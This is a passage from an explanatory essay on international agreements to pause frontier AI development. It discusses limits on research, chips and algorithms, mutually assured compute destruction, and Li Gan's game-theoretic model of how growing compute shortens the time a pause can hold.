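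They have two further reasons for limiting research. Progress can come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Steady progress would give governments some warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, but a jump might give none. Researchers might also find an entirely different way of building AI that needs far less compute, which would make the limits on training irrelevant.

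The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, but would exempt specialized uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that the medium-sized runs use only approved methods, because a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which would make them easier to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and would accept them only because they see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

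Barnett agrees that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he also recognizes that these limits would be hard to enforce. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state might not let inspectors into its classified programs even if none of them involved AI, and its rivals would then have no way to verify that none did.

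AI that can do AI research would weaken these restrictions further. Barnett points out that it could produce rapid algorithmic progress simply by running, without a large training run. Scher and colleagues' agreement allows countries to keep running existing models, so if one of those models could do AI research, its owner could use permitted chips for forbidden work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would then have to control how people use AI models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. They believed their proposal would be enough if governments adopted it soon. But models already do part of this research, so an agreement that controls only training may not be enough for much longer.

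Even a well-designed agreement could collapse quickly if countries kept their chips. Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle chips and the factories that make them, so that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could still benefit from AI, and their proposal relies on inspections and the will to enforce the rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares dismantling to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed some of their warships. Efficiency gains would make dismantling less effective too, because a country that broke the agreement would have less to rebuild.

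### The dispute over Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would limit algorithms but let compute keep growing. In the scenario, the United States and China hold back AI software from about 2030, halt frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Companies are allowed to look for new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use.

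*A short summary of AI 2040* argues against a complete and permanent pause because it would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and because a longer pause would give hidden projects more time to succeed. There are also arguments for letting chips rather than algorithms drive progress. A hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data center, and large models that reason in ordinary language are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read.

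Tom Davidson fears that the extra chips would make a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares them to flammable material stored in a city that is trying to keep out fire. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute would let AI improve itself about five times faster. By that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, self-improvement that would have taken a year without the added compute would take about two weeks (5² = 25 times faster). In 2040 it would take less than a day (5⁴ = 625 times faster).

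The 2040 figure is hard to believe. In the discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, one reader objects that some work can't be sped up with more chips. An experiment that takes a week still takes a week, however many others run at the same time. But Davidson's warning doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even a tenfold acceleration would leave other governments about five weeks to respond instead of a year.

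The banned algorithms would also accumulate. If researchers kept tripling algorithmic efficiency each year and the consortium banned every improvement, a government that broke the deal after five years could multiply its effective compute by 243 as soon as it used the banned algorithms. The real factor would be smaller, because the consortium would approve some improvements and the rules would slow research. But publishing the banned methods would also make them available to hidden projects.

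Plan A would write denial of compute into the treaty in case the deal breaks down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that under this arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, each government would be able to shut down or destroy the chips its rival had added since the deal. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that destroying them would kill no one and be less likely to start a world war.

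Davidson doubts that a government could detect a violation and respond within days, and he worries most that it would choose not to respond. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centers, China would lose its own in return. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Both would keep some older chips in storage, but China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. The Chinese government might reasonably prefer to join the race instead. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but leave nobody to stop a false alarm.

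Davidson leans toward the opposite plan, in which governments stop building chips and chip factories and let software advance slowly. If the agreement broke down, there would be less unused compute for anyone to seize. Governments could also change course more easily, since they could allow more chips later but would struggle to destroy valuable ones. The main disadvantage is that better software would leak to hidden projects. To counter this, Forethought suggests stricter security, software designed to run badly on other hardware, and a preference for algorithms that work well only at large scale. It is uncertain whether enough such algorithms exist, and Davidson isn't sure which plan is safer.

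A plan that limits only algorithms or only chips protects just half of deterrence by denial of compute. If only algorithms are limited, dangerous models still need large clusters, but the number of large clusters grows. Limiting only chips restrains that growth, but algorithmic progress lets hidden projects use fewer chips every year. Scher and colleagues would limit both, which would burden research and industry much more.

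### How long an agreement could hold

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines how growing compute could undermine a pause even if both sides follow the rules. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. In a simplified version, if the leader stops, the follower catches up in

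$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to learn, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Gan took both the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose the other values to match, so these are assumptions rather than findings. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and expect a pause by the United States alone to last only about six months before a Chinese company catches up.

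If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but they keep installing chips, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the more compute the follower has if it decides to cheat. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own program within that time.

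Whether the follower cheats depends on what it stands to gain. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the outcome, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both comply, 20% if one advances alone and 40% if both race. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoff is then

- 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both comply,
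- 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it,
- 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race, which is also what follows if the other side catches it in time.

Let *m* be the monthly rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret program, and *w* the number of months available to catch it. The chance of getting away with cheating is *e*^(−*mw*), so compliance pays at least as well as cheating if

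$$2.5 \ge 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}) + 3.2\,e^{-mw} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{0.383}{w}$$

As the follower's catch-up time *w* shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive. Monitoring at a monthly rate *m* costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so the highest rate they will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. That rate deters cheating only if *w* is at least 6.89 months. *w* falls below that in month 18.9, after which the two countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

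| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff from cooperating (racing pays 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Gan had no evidence for the values the two countries place on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also illustrative, so the date is not a forecast. Cooperation could last until month 31.8 at half that cost, but could not start at double the cost. If the leader needed a month to restart its program, the limit would move to month 14.8. If the risk of catastrophe were much higher, as it is in Gan's own simulation of a race, an agreement would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

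The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in Gan's simulation the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting on schedule. Deterrence here means only that cheating leaves a country no better off on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the date. As long as compute keeps growing, the time to respond keeps shrinking, while the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. An agreement that requires inspectors to find cheating within ten months would be adequate at the start but too slow after a year, when catching up takes only 8.61 months. Gan suggests tightening that deadline over time or ending the pause sooner. The two sides could also commit to the same safety research, which would make cooperation more valuable and,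 in the example, extend it to month 25.5.

### What efficiency gains would add

In Gan's model, only growth in compute shortens the time to respond, because both countries stop the research that makes AI more capable. If algorithms kept improving during the pause, through secret work or research that the agreement allowed, that time would shrink faster. Compute that doubles every six months grows 4× a year. With an efficiency gain of 3× a year, effective compute would grow 12× a year and double every 3.3 months. When Gan tested compute that doubles every three months, cooperation was possible only until month 10.9. Continued efficiency gains could therefore cut the life of the example agreement from about 19 months to about 11. This comparison is crude, since Gan's measure of capability probably already includes some of the benefit of better algorithms.

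Freezing the number of chips would not necessarily solve the problem. If efficiency improved 3× a year, effective compute would still double every 7.6 months, only a little more slowly than in Gan's example. At 10× a year, it would double every 3.6 months, faster than in Gan's example. Davidson's alternative therefore depends on governments keeping software progress slow.

Plan A looks somewhat better on this measure than Gan's example suggests. According to the figures Davidson cites, compute in the scenario grows only about 1.3× to 2× a year from 2034 to 2040, compared with Gan's 4×. The time to respond would shrink more slowly during the five-year halt, as long as the limits on algorithms held.

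Gan's results also suggest that keeping algorithms secret could be more useful than slowing the supply of chips. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, whereas halving the growth of its own research capacity adds only 1.3 months. The model doesn't include the cost or difficulty of either measure. Secrecy would conflict with Plan A, which requires companies to publish their research, partly so that each government can see what the other is doing. That openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it gives the leader's latest methods to a follower that decides to cheat.
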